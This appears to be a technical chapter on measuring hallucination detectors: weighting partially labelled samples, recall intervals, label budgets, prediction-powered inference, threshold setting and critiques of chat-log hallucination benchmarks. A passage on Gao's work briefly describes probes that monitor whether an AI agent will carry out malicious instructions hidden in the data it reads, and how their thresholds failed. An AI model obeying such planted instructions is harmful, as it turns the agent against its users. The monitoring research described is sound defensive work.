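A classifier with 49,164 inputs and 400 examples can easily memorise its training data. In *Grounding Probes*, the largest observer's probe, with default settings and without the reduction to 512 numbers, fitted its training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on the test. Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation, because 0.80 is still well above chance and DRIFT reached 0.91 on HaluBench with the same number of training examples.

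The choice of tokens doesn't explain DRIFT's result either, because both probes average over the answer. It may partly explain SAPLMA's poor result, since SAPLMA uses only the last token. In preliminary tests for *Grounding Probes*, averaging beat using the second-to-last token by at least 0.10.

The largest observer didn't rely mainly on recognising the task, since it scored between 0.84 and 0.88 within each task. It didn't rely mainly on answer length either, since comparing only answers of similar length lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.881. Recognising the task could still have helped the observers, because errors are most common in the data-to-text task. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's sample may leave out that task, since they describe the sample as news and question answering.

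The most worrying difference is who wrote the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the model responds freely and that experts label the answers afterwards, but their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote none of RAGTruth's original answers. If they had it write new answers and kept the old labels, those labels would describe different texts, and scores near 0.5 would be unsurprising. If they used the original answers, Llama-3.3-70B was an observer too, and its score of 0.47 is hard to explain when much smaller observers reach 0.88.

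The observer result is more credible because it is based on far more data and its labels clearly belong to the answers. Running DRIFT on the original answers with the full training set would probably show which result is right.

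## Estimating error rates from the labelled sample

An evaluator who knows each answer's inclusion probability can correct the bias of an uneven sample with simple arithmetic, but this correction can't make up for a sample that contains very few of the hallucinations the detector missed.

### Weighting each labelled answer

Each labelled answer gets a weight, w, equal to one divided by its inclusion probability. If the evaluator drew one in every 87 unflagged answers, each of them stands for 87 answers in the log. The estimates are then

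recall = (total w of flagged hallucinated answers) / (total w of all hallucinated answers)

false positive rate = (total w of flagged sound answers) / (total w of all sound answers)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In the running example, the detector flagged 13,000 of 100,000 answers, and the evaluator labelled 1,000 of the flagged answers and 1,000 of the unflagged ones.

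| | Labelled answers | Weight | Estimate for the log | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, flagged | 269 | 13 | 3,497 | 3,500 |
| Hallucinated, not flagged | 17 | 87 | 1,479 | 1,500 |
| Sound, flagged | 731 | 13 | 9,503 | 9,500 |
| Sound, not flagged | 983 | 87 | 85,521 | 85,500 |

Recall is 3,497 out of 4,976, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 9,503 out of 95,024, or 10%. Without weights, the same labels would put recall at 94% and the false positive rate at 43%. AUROC can also be corrected by weighting each pair of a hallucinated and a sound answer by the product of their two weights.

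The correction that Begg and Greenes published for medical tests gives the same result through a different calculation. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* presents it as filling in a table. Of the labelled flagged answers, 26.9% are hallucinated. The evaluator assumes the same share for the 12,000 unlabelled flagged answers, which adds 3,228 hallucinations to the 269 already labelled. Of the labelled unflagged answers, 1.7% are hallucinated, and applying that share to the unlabelled unflagged answers adds 1,462 to the 17 already labelled.

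Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply the method to a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 also had the definitive X-ray of their arteries, including 30% of those with a positive scan but 3% of those with a negative one. Among these 471, the scan appeared to detect 97.5% of heart disease cases. Correction lowered the estimated recall to 81.9% and the estimated false positive rate from 86% to 41%.

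The correction assumes that, within the flagged and unflagged groups, selection did not depend on whether the answer was hallucinated. If selection also depended on something the log records, such as language, the evaluator can apply the correction separately for each language. In the heart data, adjusting for the patients' age changed recall from 82% to 84%.

### How seventeen answers decide the result

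The margin of error for recall is wider than the roughly 5 percentage points that a sample with 286 hallucinations might suggest, because the estimate of missed hallucinations depends on just 17 answers, each counted as 87. By chance, another sample of the same size could easily contain as few as 9 or as many as 26, which would put the estimated recall anywhere from 82% down to 61%. By Begg and Greenes's formula for the margin of error, about 95% of the variance in the recall estimate comes from the unflagged answers.

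Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a case, because they can check only a sample of the documents the search didn't return. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compared ways of calculating the uncertainty in recall. In simulations, treating all the relevant documents as one simple sample gave 95% intervals that contained the true recall only 70% of the time. The usual bell-curve formula did better, at 86%. But when Webber used it to reanalyse a 2009 competition between search systems, it gave one system a recall interval of 49% to 107%, even though recall cannot exceed 100%.

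Webber recommends estimating the interval from random draws instead. For each group, the evaluator works out which numbers of relevant documents are plausible given the sample. The evaluator then draws many random pairs of these numbers, one from each group, and calculates recall for each pair. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. In the simulations, intervals calculated this way contained the true recall 95% of the time. With the labels in the example, the interval would run from about 60% to 80%.

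Small samples also tend to make the detector look better than it is. If the evaluator labels only 100 unflagged answers, there is an 18% chance that none of them is hallucinated, and the estimated recall would then be 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who test their own systems a reason to keep samples small. Reporting an interval removes most of that advantage, because the interval gets wider as the sample shrinks.

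### How many labels a test needs

The number of hallucinations in a uniform sample limits the precision of the recall estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates how many positive examples a test needs for a given margin of error. The table applies those figures to a detector with 70% recall.

| Margin of error on recall | Hallucinated answers needed | Labels needed at a 5% base rate | Labels needed at a 1% base rate |
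|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 78 | 1,560 | 7,800 |
| 7.5 points | 140 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| 5 points | 320 | 6,400 | 32,000 |
| 2.5 points | 1,288 | 25,760 | 128,800 |

At a 1% base rate, 10,000 labelled answers would include about 100 hallucinations, giving a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Professional checking cost roughly $85 per answer in the study by Niwa and colleagues. At that price, reaching a margin of 5 points would cost about $2.7 million. The last figure in the table is larger than the number of answers in the example log.

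Testing a better detector takes fewer labels. At 90% recall, 145 hallucinated answers are enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. For uniform draws, Anglin advises against the textbook formula, which gives too narrow a margin when samples are small or recall is high. The Agresti–Coull interval is a simple fix that adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before applying the formula.

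### Dividing the budget between groups

The evaluator can choose how many of the 2,000 labels to use on flagged answers. The table shows the margins of error for several choices, assuming the evaluator weights the labels by the known number of answers in each group.

| Flagged answers labelled | Unflagged answers labelled | Margin on recall | Margin on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 1,740 | 8.6 points | 5.4 points |
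| 400 | 1,600 | 8.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,600 | 400 | 15.6 points | 2.2 points |

The first row shows the split that a uniform draw would produce on average. It measures recall about as well as any other split, so stratifying by the flag alone does almost nothing to improve the recall estimate. An even split is a reasonable compromise if the operator cares about reviewers' workload, which depends on precision, as much as about missed errors.

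For recall, the best number of labels in each group is proportional to √((1 − h)/h), where h is the share of hallucinated answers in the group. In the example, this puts 18% of the labels on flagged answers. Webber found that a 20:80 split gave nearly the narrowest interval on recall for search systems of varying quality, but warns that this split makes precision harder to measure.

Dividing the unflagged answers further by score helps more. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends this for social media companies, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under EU law.

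If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the 20,000 unflagged answers closest to the threshold contain about 1,000 of the missed hallucinations, and the other 67,000 contain about 500. If the evaluator labels 390 flagged answers, 690 near the threshold and 920 from the rest, the margin of error on recall falls from 8.5 to 7.7 points, a modest gain that is about the same as 400 extra labels would bring.

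An evaluator can also give every answer its own inclusion probability. Pinterest has done this daily for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which favours items with many views and high risk scores, then weights the results to correct for this. For the same number of labels, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

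Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate worse. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, making the chance of selection proportional to the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. A confident hallucination with a low score might have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection. If selected, it counts as 5,000 answers and sharply raises the estimated error rate.

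The ideal split of labels between groups depends on how many hallucinations each group contains, which the evaluator doesn't know before labelling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) therefore divides the budget in proportion to group size and favours likely errors only within each group. On credit card default data, this matched random sampling with 1.4 times as many labels, while favouring likely errors without grouping gained almost nothing. But on handwritten digits, grouping reduced the gain from 3.4 times to 2.2 times. A pilot of a few hundred labels can give the evaluator a rough idea of what to expect.

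### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for leaving out answers that had no chance of being sampled. If an evaluator skips the 67,000 lowest-scoring answers in the example because they seem safe, the remaining answers contain 3,500 caught hallucinations and 1,000 missed ones, so recall appears to be 78% instead of 70%.

The evaluator can limit this error by labelling a small random sample of the skipped answers. If a sample of 300 contains no hallucinations, the rate among all the skipped answers is very likely below 1%. If so, the count misses at most 670 hallucinations and recall is at least 68%, apart from sampling error in the other groups. Pinterest avoids the problem by adding a small constant to every item's chance of selection and assigning a typical risk score to items that lack one.

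Weighting also fails if selection depended on the error itself in a way the log doesn't record, as with user complaints. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports.

Arifin and Yusof extend Begg and Greenes's method to bound the result. The evaluator assumes a range for k, the chance that a hallucinated answer enters the sample divided by the chance that a sound one does. The odds that an answer in the sample is hallucinated are k times the true odds, so the evaluator divides them by k.

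Suppose the evaluator has a random sample of flagged answers but knows about the unflagged ones only through 1,000 complaints, 100 of which concern hallucinations. The odds of hallucination among these complaints are 100 to 900. The table shows what these odds imply for all 87,000 unflagged answers.

| Assumed k | Missed hallucinations in the log | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,700 | 29% |
| 4 | 2,350 | 60% |
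| 10 | 960 | 79% |
| 20 | 480 | 88% |

An evaluator who can defend a range of 4 to 10 can say that recall is probably between 60% and 79%. A wider range makes the result nearly useless. Even a small random sample of unflagged answers would be better than any such argument.

The heart data show how much the estimate can depend on this assumption. Arifin and Yusof also tried a model in which a doctor's decision to order the X-ray could depend on the disease itself. With the same patients, the scan's estimated recall was then 71% instead of 82%. Doctors may well have noticed symptoms that the data don't include, but the data can't show which figure is right.

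### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a large set of machine labels with a smaller set of human ones. Let f be the machine's label for an answer and y the human's, with 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound. The machine labels N answers, and both label another n, all drawn at random from the same traffic. The estimated base rate is

(average of f over the N answers) + (average of y − f over the n answers).

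For example, a machine labels 20,000 answers and marks 1,090 of them, or 5.45%, as hallucinated. On 1,000 other answers it marks 55, while human checkers find 50, so the machine's rate on that sample is 0.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 5.45% gives a corrected estimate of 4.95%. If the machine wrongly marked 10 of the 1,000 and missed 5, the margin of error is about 0.8 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 1.4 points, and reducing that to 0.8 would take about 2,700 human labels.

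Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't need the machine's recall or false positive rate from an earlier audit, because the human labels come from the same traffic. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. The estimate's variance has one part that shrinks with more machine labels and another that shrinks only with more human labels, so adding machine labels hardly helps once there are plenty.

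A bad labeller can make the basic formula worse than ignoring the machine. With the error rates from Obeso and colleagues' Wikipedia audit, the margin in the example would be 2.3 points. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a version that avoids this by multiplying the machine's contribution by a number λ:

The estimated error rate is (average of y over the n answers) + λ × (average of f over the N answers − average of f over the n answers).

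Setting λ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human labels. The evaluator calculates the best value from the data. For the bad labeller it is about 0.2, and the margin falls to 1.3 points, slightly smaller than with human labels alone.

Merad and colleagues tested the method on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an AI assistant behaved unsafely. The true rate was 52.5%, but a language model's labels gave 65.5%. They hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the rate, and repeated this 1,000 times, keeping a different set of 100 each time. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as their confidence level implied, while intervals based on the model's labels alone contained it far too rarely.

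To estimate recall, the evaluator can apply the formula separately to flagged and unflagged answers and use the two corrected rates in place of the rates from human labels alone. This works even if the machine and the detector make the same mistakes, because the human labels measure the machine's errors in each group. But the gain is smaller for unflagged answers, where it matters most. Only 1.7% of them are hallucinated, so a machine that wrongly marks even 1% of sound answers as hallucinated adds a lot of noise. If it also catches 90% of hallucinations, 1,000 human labels of unflagged answers plus 20,000 machine labels give about the same precision as 1,300 human labels alone.

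*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planning a test as if the machine labels were correct leads to samples that are too small. The evaluator can get a realistic estimate of the machine's error rate from a pilot in which people check some of its labels.

Repeated tests need another adjustment. An operator who checks weekly whether the hallucination rate has risen above a limit, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Merad and colleagues' software can calculate bounds that hold for all the weeks together. These bounds are wider than those for a single test, so the operator will notice a real increase somewhat later.

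### Several answers from the same user

The design effect measures how much information a sample loses when several answers come from the same user. If each user contributes m answers and ρ is the correlation between the detector's successes on two answers to the same user, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 answers per user and a within-user correlation ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. A sample of 2,000 answers then gives about the same precision as 690 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all 2,000 were independent.

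For recall, m is the number of hallucinated answers per user, because the other answers don't affect recall. If 100 hallucinations come from 100 users, clustering doesn't reduce the precision of the estimate, but if they come from 20 users, the design effect is 1.4 and the estimate is only as precise as one from about 71 independent hallucinations.

Anglin suggests using the average m when users contribute different numbers of answers. That may be fine for a typical study, but the counts in production logs can be very uneven. Suppose 990 users contribute one answer each and 10 users contribute 101 each. The average is 2, which gives a design effect of 1.1. The exact formula replaces the average with the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, which is 51.5 here. The design effect is then about 6, so these 2,000 answers give about as much information as 330 independent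 ones.

An evaluator can also estimate the uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole users at random with replacement, recalculates recall, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, even an improved version of this method produced intervals that contained the true value only 92% of the time. Resampling each person's texts as well raised that to 95%. Corrected formulas did equally well if they accounted for the small number of people.

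*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for ordinary language-model tests, where several questions may be about the same passage. For business traffic, the group should probably be the whole company, as it is when separating training data from test data.

### Precision at other base rates

The sample of flagged answers measures precision directly, but only for the log it came from. For the same detector, the table applies the earlier precision formula to 100,000 answers at three base rates.

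| Base rate | Flagged answers | Hallucinated among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 28,600 | 21,700 | 76% |
| 5% | 13,000 | 3,500 | 27% |
| 1% | 10,600 | 700 | 7% |

This detector looks useful on a test set where 31% of the answers are hallucinated. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would read about 15 flagged answers for each hallucination they found. For the same number of answers, their workload would be less than two thirds lower than on the test set, because most of the flags would be false alarms. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of 3.7% at a 5% base rate and 0.7% at a 1% base rate.

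The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same, which is often doubtful. If the operator wants the precision for one product or language, labelling a few hundred of its flagged answers is safer than calculating.

### Choosing the threshold on separate answers

The evaluator needs separate labelled answers for choosing the threshold, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the number required. If the evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among m sound answers, the chance that more than 5% of new sound answers will exceed it is at most 0.95 to the power of m, which falls below 5% once m reaches 59. For the same 5% chance, limiting false alarms to 10% of sound answers requires 29 answers, and limiting them to 1% requires 299.

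These are bare minimums, because a threshold above every sound answer in the set may also be above most hallucinations. With more sound answers, the evaluator can safely choose a lower threshold. For a limit of 5%, Gao's rule allows a threshold at the second-highest score among 100 sound answers, or at the twelfth-highest among 372.

The examples also have to be independent and come from the same kind of traffic as the new ones. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. A threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 18.7%, and a version that also used the text produced them in 20%. A rate as high as 18.7% would occur by chance only about once in 600 tests, so the new cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold.

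Another probe in the same experiment had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe action at the threshold meant for 5%. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent sound examples and declined to set any threshold. None of these probes was designed to detect hallucinations, but the same statistics apply to hallucination probes.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts false alarms per answer or per conversation. Gao calculates that a probe with ten independent chances of a false alarm per task, each with a 5% probability, will flag 40% of sound tasks. An operator who pays reviewers per conversation should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each sound conversation, not the scores of single answers.

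The evaluator also has to use the weights when choosing a threshold. In the example's sample of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers, high-scoring sound answers are heavily overrepresented. A threshold that flags 10% of the sound answers in the sample would flag only about 2.3% of those in the log. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, recall would drop from 70% to about 43%.

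### What to report

Anglin searched informally for psychology articles that measured how well language models classify text, and fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. Without such a measure, readers can't tell whether a recall of 70% rests on 17 missed hallucinations or 1,700. A report on a hallucination detector should include:

- the target traffic, the dates and model version, and what the log leaves out
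- the definition of a hallucination, the unit (answer, entity or conversation), and the treatment of refusals and unverifiable claims
- how answers entered the sample, with the inclusion probability for each group and the number of answers that had no chance of selection
- the raw number of hallucinated and sound answers in each group, flagged and unflagged, before weighting
- who or what labelled the answers, whether they could see the detector's scores, and how often they were wrong
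- whether the activations came from live capture or replay, and how many sampled answers lacked them
- the threshold and the separate data used to choose it
- recall, false positive rate and precision at that threshold, with intervals that allow for several answers from one user
- the base rate, and the precision to expect at other plausible base rates

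## Hallucination test sets built from chat logs, examined step by step

Companies rarely release their own logs, so researchers have built hallucination test sets from public ones. Three of these sets differ in how much of each conversation they keep. AuthenHallu, from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), keeps the user's question and the answer the model gave at the time. *HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) keeps only the questions. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the names of people, places, products and other things that users mentioned. In the two older sets, new models write the answers, so only AuthenHallu contains errors that a real user received.

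### From a million conversations to 400

Ren and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2023 collection of conversations with 25 models. They didn't test how any of these steps changed the results, so the right-hand column of the table is inference.

| Step | Dialogues left | Probable effect on the hallucinations in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the whole collection | 1,000,000 | |
| Keep only English | not reported | Removes errors in languages the models knew less well |
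| Drop dialogues with redacted names | not reported | Removes many errors about people |
| Keep only dialogues with exactly two exchanges | not reported | Removes errors on single questions and those that build up over long conversations |
| Drop unsafe content | not reported | Removes errors about drugs, weapons and sex |
| Keep only questions of 3 to 156 words | not reported | Removes misreadings of long pasted documents |
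| Drop duplicates and empty messages | about 48,000 | Makes repeated errors look rarer than they were |
| Drop topics involving stories or code | about 25,600 | Removes invented functions, and false facts inside stories |
| Take the dialogues nearest each topic's centre | 400 | Favours errors on typical questions |

Before the last step, the filters had already excluded more than 97% of the conversations.

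Dropping redacted names probably does the most harm to a test of an entity probe. It may also have lowered the hallucination rate, because models tend to know less about people than about places. In WildHallucinations, web pages supported 67% of Llama-3-8B's claims about people and 86% of its claims about places.

The safety filter let some harmful prompts through, and one of the paper's own examples is a question about how to make amphetamines. The filter relied on automatic labels from OpenAI's moderation tool, which Zheng and colleagues warn may miss a lot of harmful content.

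Ren and colleagues say they removed stories and code because such text is hard to judge objectively. But they sorted the first questions into 45 topics and report results for only 24, and some of the missing 21 don't seem to be about stories or code. One is "Text Processing & Natural Language Tasks", whose keywords include "extract", "given" and "context". Without it, the set probably lacks many answers that a checker could have compared with a supplied text. Another missing topic, "LLMs & Open-Source AI Models", would probably have raised the average hallucination rate, since the two most similar topics in the set have rates of about 42%.

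Stories can contain real errors too. For *WildClaims* (2025), Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues drew 3,000 English conversations at random from WildChat, after excluding mathematics and programming, and used a language model to find factual claims worth checking. Between 41% and 58% of the creative-writing answers contained at least one such claim, depending on the extraction method. In one answer, a scenario about English knights visiting Japan in the 14th century, the model presents the samurai code of Bushido as already existing.

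The questions and answers selected for AuthenHallu are also shorter than those in the full collection. Its questions average 20 tokens, compared with about 70, and its answers average 134, compared with about 215. Shorter answers have fewer opportunities for errors, so the hallucination rate per answer is probably lower than in a random sample.

### Why the dialogues nearest a centre are not a random sample

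Ren and colleagues formed the topics by using a small encoder to turn each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions end up close together. They then grouped the questions into clusters with k-means, a standard method. Each cluster got a share of the 400 places in proportion to its size. A cluster of 2,062 dialogues, for example, got 32 places, which went to the dialogues closest to the cluster's centre, the average position of its members.

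The proportional shares keep the sample's mix of topics close to that of the filtered log. However, selection within a cluster wasn't random. The 32 nearest dialogues were certain to be selected, and weighting can't make the sample represent the other 2,030 because they had no chance of selection.

Suppose that 20% of the 500 most typical dialogues in this cluster contain a hallucination, as do 40% of the other 1,562. The true rate is 35%, but the 32 most typical dialogues would give an estimate of about 20%, and so would the 300 most typical. A random sample of 32 would take no more work to label and would be right on average. Its margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, but this would shrink with a larger sample.

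The bias could go in either direction. Typical questions may be easier, because models have seen more text about them. But the keywords for the topic of dates and calendars start with "today", "time", "day" and "date", so its most typical questions may well ask for the current date, which a 2023 model without a clock could only guess. That might explain the topic's 60% hallucination rate better than weak reasoning about time, which is the explanation Ren and colleagues suggest. Reading the selected dialogues would settle the question.

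Near-identical messages can make the bias worse. Zheng and colleagues clustered the collection with the same encoder and found its templated prompts near some of the centres. A large batch of such messages pulls the centre towards itself and can then take most of the cluster's places. Ren and colleagues removed duplicates, but messages that filled in the same template with different details could easily have remained.

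### What the labels show

Three annotators with computer science backgrounds independently labelled 200 of the dialogues, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone. Of the 800 answers, 251 (31.4%) contain a hallucination. Of these, 157 conflict with facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with something the model had written.

The second group includes answers that missed the question. When the user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described the drug instead, and the annotators counted this as a hallucination. Under the definition used here it isn't one, because the answer is neither false nor unsupported. If none of the 85 counted, the rate would fall to 20.8%. Some of them probably contradict what the user supplied, so the rate under this definition is between 20.8% and the original rate.

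Agreement among the three annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591. At this hallucination rate, that means a pair of annotators gave the same label to about 82% of answers on average.

The half of AuthenHallu that one person labelled may undercount hallucinations. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found that first-pass annotators of medical chatbot answers often missed errors that later reviewers confirmed. Comparing the two halves' hallucination rates would be a quick check.

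The rate varies widely by topic. It is 60% for mathematics, 36% for medicine, 17% for business writing and zero for six topics, most of them greetings, jokes or tests of the chatbot. But an average topic has only about 33 answers, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

Ren and colleagues also asked six language models to find the hallucinations. The best, Qwen-3-32B, reached an F1 score of 63.9%, or 64.3% when it could see the first exchange while judging the second. Flagging every answer as hallucinated would give an F1 score of 48%. Qwen's recall of 65% and precision of 63% imply a false positive rate of about 17%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would drop to 17% on traffic where 5% of answers are hallucinated.

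The paper calls this performance inadequate, but disagreement between annotators may partly explain it. When Ren and colleagues compared the annotators with each other in the same way, the average F1 score was only 73.8%.

### What the 31.4% can estimate

The figure is less precise than it would be with 800 independent answers, even as a description of the filtered dialogues, because hallucinations cluster within dialogues. The 251 hallucinated answers come from 163 dialogues, of which 88 contain two and 75 contain one. If errors occurred independently, only about 39 dialogues would contain two. The correlation between the two answers in a dialogue is about 0.56, which gives a design effect of 1.56. The set therefore provides about as much information on the rate as 510 independent answers.

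The rate also reflects which models people used in 2023. Vicuna-13B wrote 46% of the dialogues, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and three versions of Claude together wrote 7%. The 31.4% therefore comes mostly from small open models that are now more than three years old, and it can't serve as the base rate for a current assistant.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much a hallucination rate can depend on this kind of mix. Its annotators checked three open models' answers to the same 300 questions. The rate ranged from 38% to 51% across models, and from 30% to 72% across question sources. The paper warns against treating its figures as estimates of how common hallucinations are in general.

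The error rate also depends on which conversations are counted. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in 12 of the answers. 9 of those 12 answers contained an error, so the error rate is 18% across all the conversations but 75% across those with factual claims. AuthenHallu includes greetings and jokes, so its rate among answers with factual claims must be higher than its overall rate of 31.4%.

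Researchers can still use AuthenHallu to compare detectors. If one detector catches many more of the dataset's 251 hallucinations than another at the same false positive rate, that is evidence that it is better at detecting errors that arose in real use, though only on typical questions.

### How to test a probe on AuthenHallu

Ren and colleagues tested only prompted language models. Testing a probe is harder because the set contains text without activations, and its labels apply only to the original answers. The closed models' activations are unavailable, and each of the other 19 models would need its own probe. Only Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and Alpaca-13B generated more than 15 dialogues each.

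The most practical choice is Vicuna-13B, with 183 dialogues and 366 answers. If its hallucination rate is average, about 115 of those answers are hallucinated, which gives a margin of error of at least 8 points on a recall of 70%. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Identify the version. Vicuna's developers released several in 2023, but the paper's list of models says only "vicuna-13b". The evaluator can replay each answer through every version and keep the one that makes its words most probable.
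2. Rebuild the full prompt, including the markers between turns, from the website's public code.
3. Train the probe on other Vicuna answers. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about 490,000 conversations with this model, and a language model with web search could label a few thousand of the answers.
4. Replay the 366 test answers, score them, and report recall separately for conflicts with facts and conflicts with the input.

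AuthenHallu labels whole answers, so it can't show whether an entity probe flagged the right name.

An observer model could process all 800 answers in one run, but that would test only the observer-based detector.

### HaluEval-Wild and its double selection

Zhu and colleagues took their questions from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. People probably share funny, impressive or strikingly wrong answers more often than ordinary ones.

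The researchers then picked out the hard questions. They looked for ChatGPT replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and trained a classifier to recognise the questions that lead to such replies. The classifier selected 8,067 questions, which GPT-4 sorted into five categories, including complex reasoning and confused questions. People checked the sorting. Finally, the researchers gave the questions to Alpaca, a weak model from 2023, and dropped those it answered without hallucinating, until each category had 100 questions.

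The effects of two such selections multiply. Suppose that 10% of all conversations contain a glaring error, and that users are three times as likely to share those conversations. Then 25% of the shared conversations contain one. If the weak model fails on 90% of the questions behind these errors and on 30% of the rest, keeping only the questions it fails raises the share to 50%.

The phrases are a questionable guide to hallucination. "I'm sorry, but" usually introduces a refusal or disclaimer and rarely appears in confident false answers, which are the errors an operator most needs a detector to catch.

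Alpaca's 99% hallucination rate on the final set is a result of the filter. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 19% and Vicuna-13B's was 62%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models trained on the output of stronger models, as Vicuna was, are more prone to hallucinate. The filter may have exaggerated this effect, since Alpaca was trained in a similar way and may fail on similar questions. Vicuna's rate was also only slightly higher than the 60% of Llama-2-Chat 70B, which wasn't trained that way.

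The labels are also weak. GPT-4 judges each new answer against a reference that GPT-4 wrote using web search. Experts reviewed GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 20 of the questions and agreed with the judge on 14. Of the seven answers that the experts or the judge marked as hallucinated, both marked only one.

HaluEval-Wild is now mainly of historical interest. One of its categories covers requests involving images, sound or video, and another includes requests for live information. Many current assistants can handle both.

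Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a later set of questions, *FactBench*, from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They dropped 48.5% of 294,333 distinct prompts as outliers that fit no topic, then kept prompts whose answers were checkable and useful to many people. They did not sample at random because that might include unclear or overly specific requests, many of which real users send.

From the remaining 4,200 prompts, they took the 1,000 whose logged answers had the highest hallucination scores:

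score = (unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) / √(all checkable claims)

The square root gives longer answers higher scores at the same error rate. An answer with 10 unsupported claims out of 100 scores 1.0, while one with 1 out of 10 scores 0.32.

### WildHallucinations and its fixed prompt

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues used language models to pick out proper names in WildChat users' English messages and to drop names with more than one meaning. They then searched the web for each name and dropped those for which they found no usable page. This left 7,917 names, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page among their sources.

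For each name, every model gets the prompt "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [name]". An automatic system then splits each answer into claims and checks them against the saved web pages.

This prompt replaces whatever the user wanted with a request for a short encyclopaedia entry. Someone who mentions GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a server, probably wants help with code, and someone who mentions the Boston Celtics may want a prediction for tonight's game. So the test can't measure errors in instructions, calculations, summaries of pasted text or replies to follow-up questions.

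The filters remove other kinds of error. The set contains no shared names, so it can't be used to test whether a model confuses two people with the same name. Every name belongs to something that can be found online, so the set also can't be used to test how a model or a probe behaves when a user asks about a private person or a book that doesn't exist. Each name counts once, so a name that a thousand users mentioned has the same weight as one that came up a single time.

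The wording also makes it easy for a model to decline to answer. Claude 3 Haiku did so for 27% of the names, yet it ranked first for the share of supported claims (93.4%) because that score excludes refusals. On a stricter score that counts refusals as failures, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored higher.

The set is still useful for testing an entity probe on names that matter to users. Llama-3-8B makes about 27 claims per answer, roughly six of them unsupported, so even a few hundred answers contain many errors. But the prompt resembles the requests for detailed factual text that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probe, so a good result would be weak evidence of how the probe performs on ordinary traffic.

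### Newer data

AuthenHallu doesn't seem to have grown since its release. The conference version, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (2026), reports the same 31.4% hallucination rate. *WildClaims* is closer to a random sample, but its labels show only whether a claim is worth checking, not whether it's true. ChatGPT wrote the answers, so a detector would have to use activations from another model reading them.

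*K-FinHallu* (2026), a study of chatbots in Korean finance, provides the most realistic recent estimate of a hallucination rate. Human assessors read 2,265 answers from a deployed system and flagged 960 as errors. Financial experts examined 434 of these and confirmed 224, or 51.6%, as hallucinations. If the same share applies to all 960, then 21.9% of all 2,265 answers were hallucinations. This estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the flagged answers and that the assessors missed no hallucinations. Outsiders can't test a detector on these answers because they contain private customer exchanges that the researchers can't release.

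Large comparisons of detectors still rely on curated questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors, including some that read activations, on 17 data sets, none of which comes from a chat log.

The table compares the three main sets.

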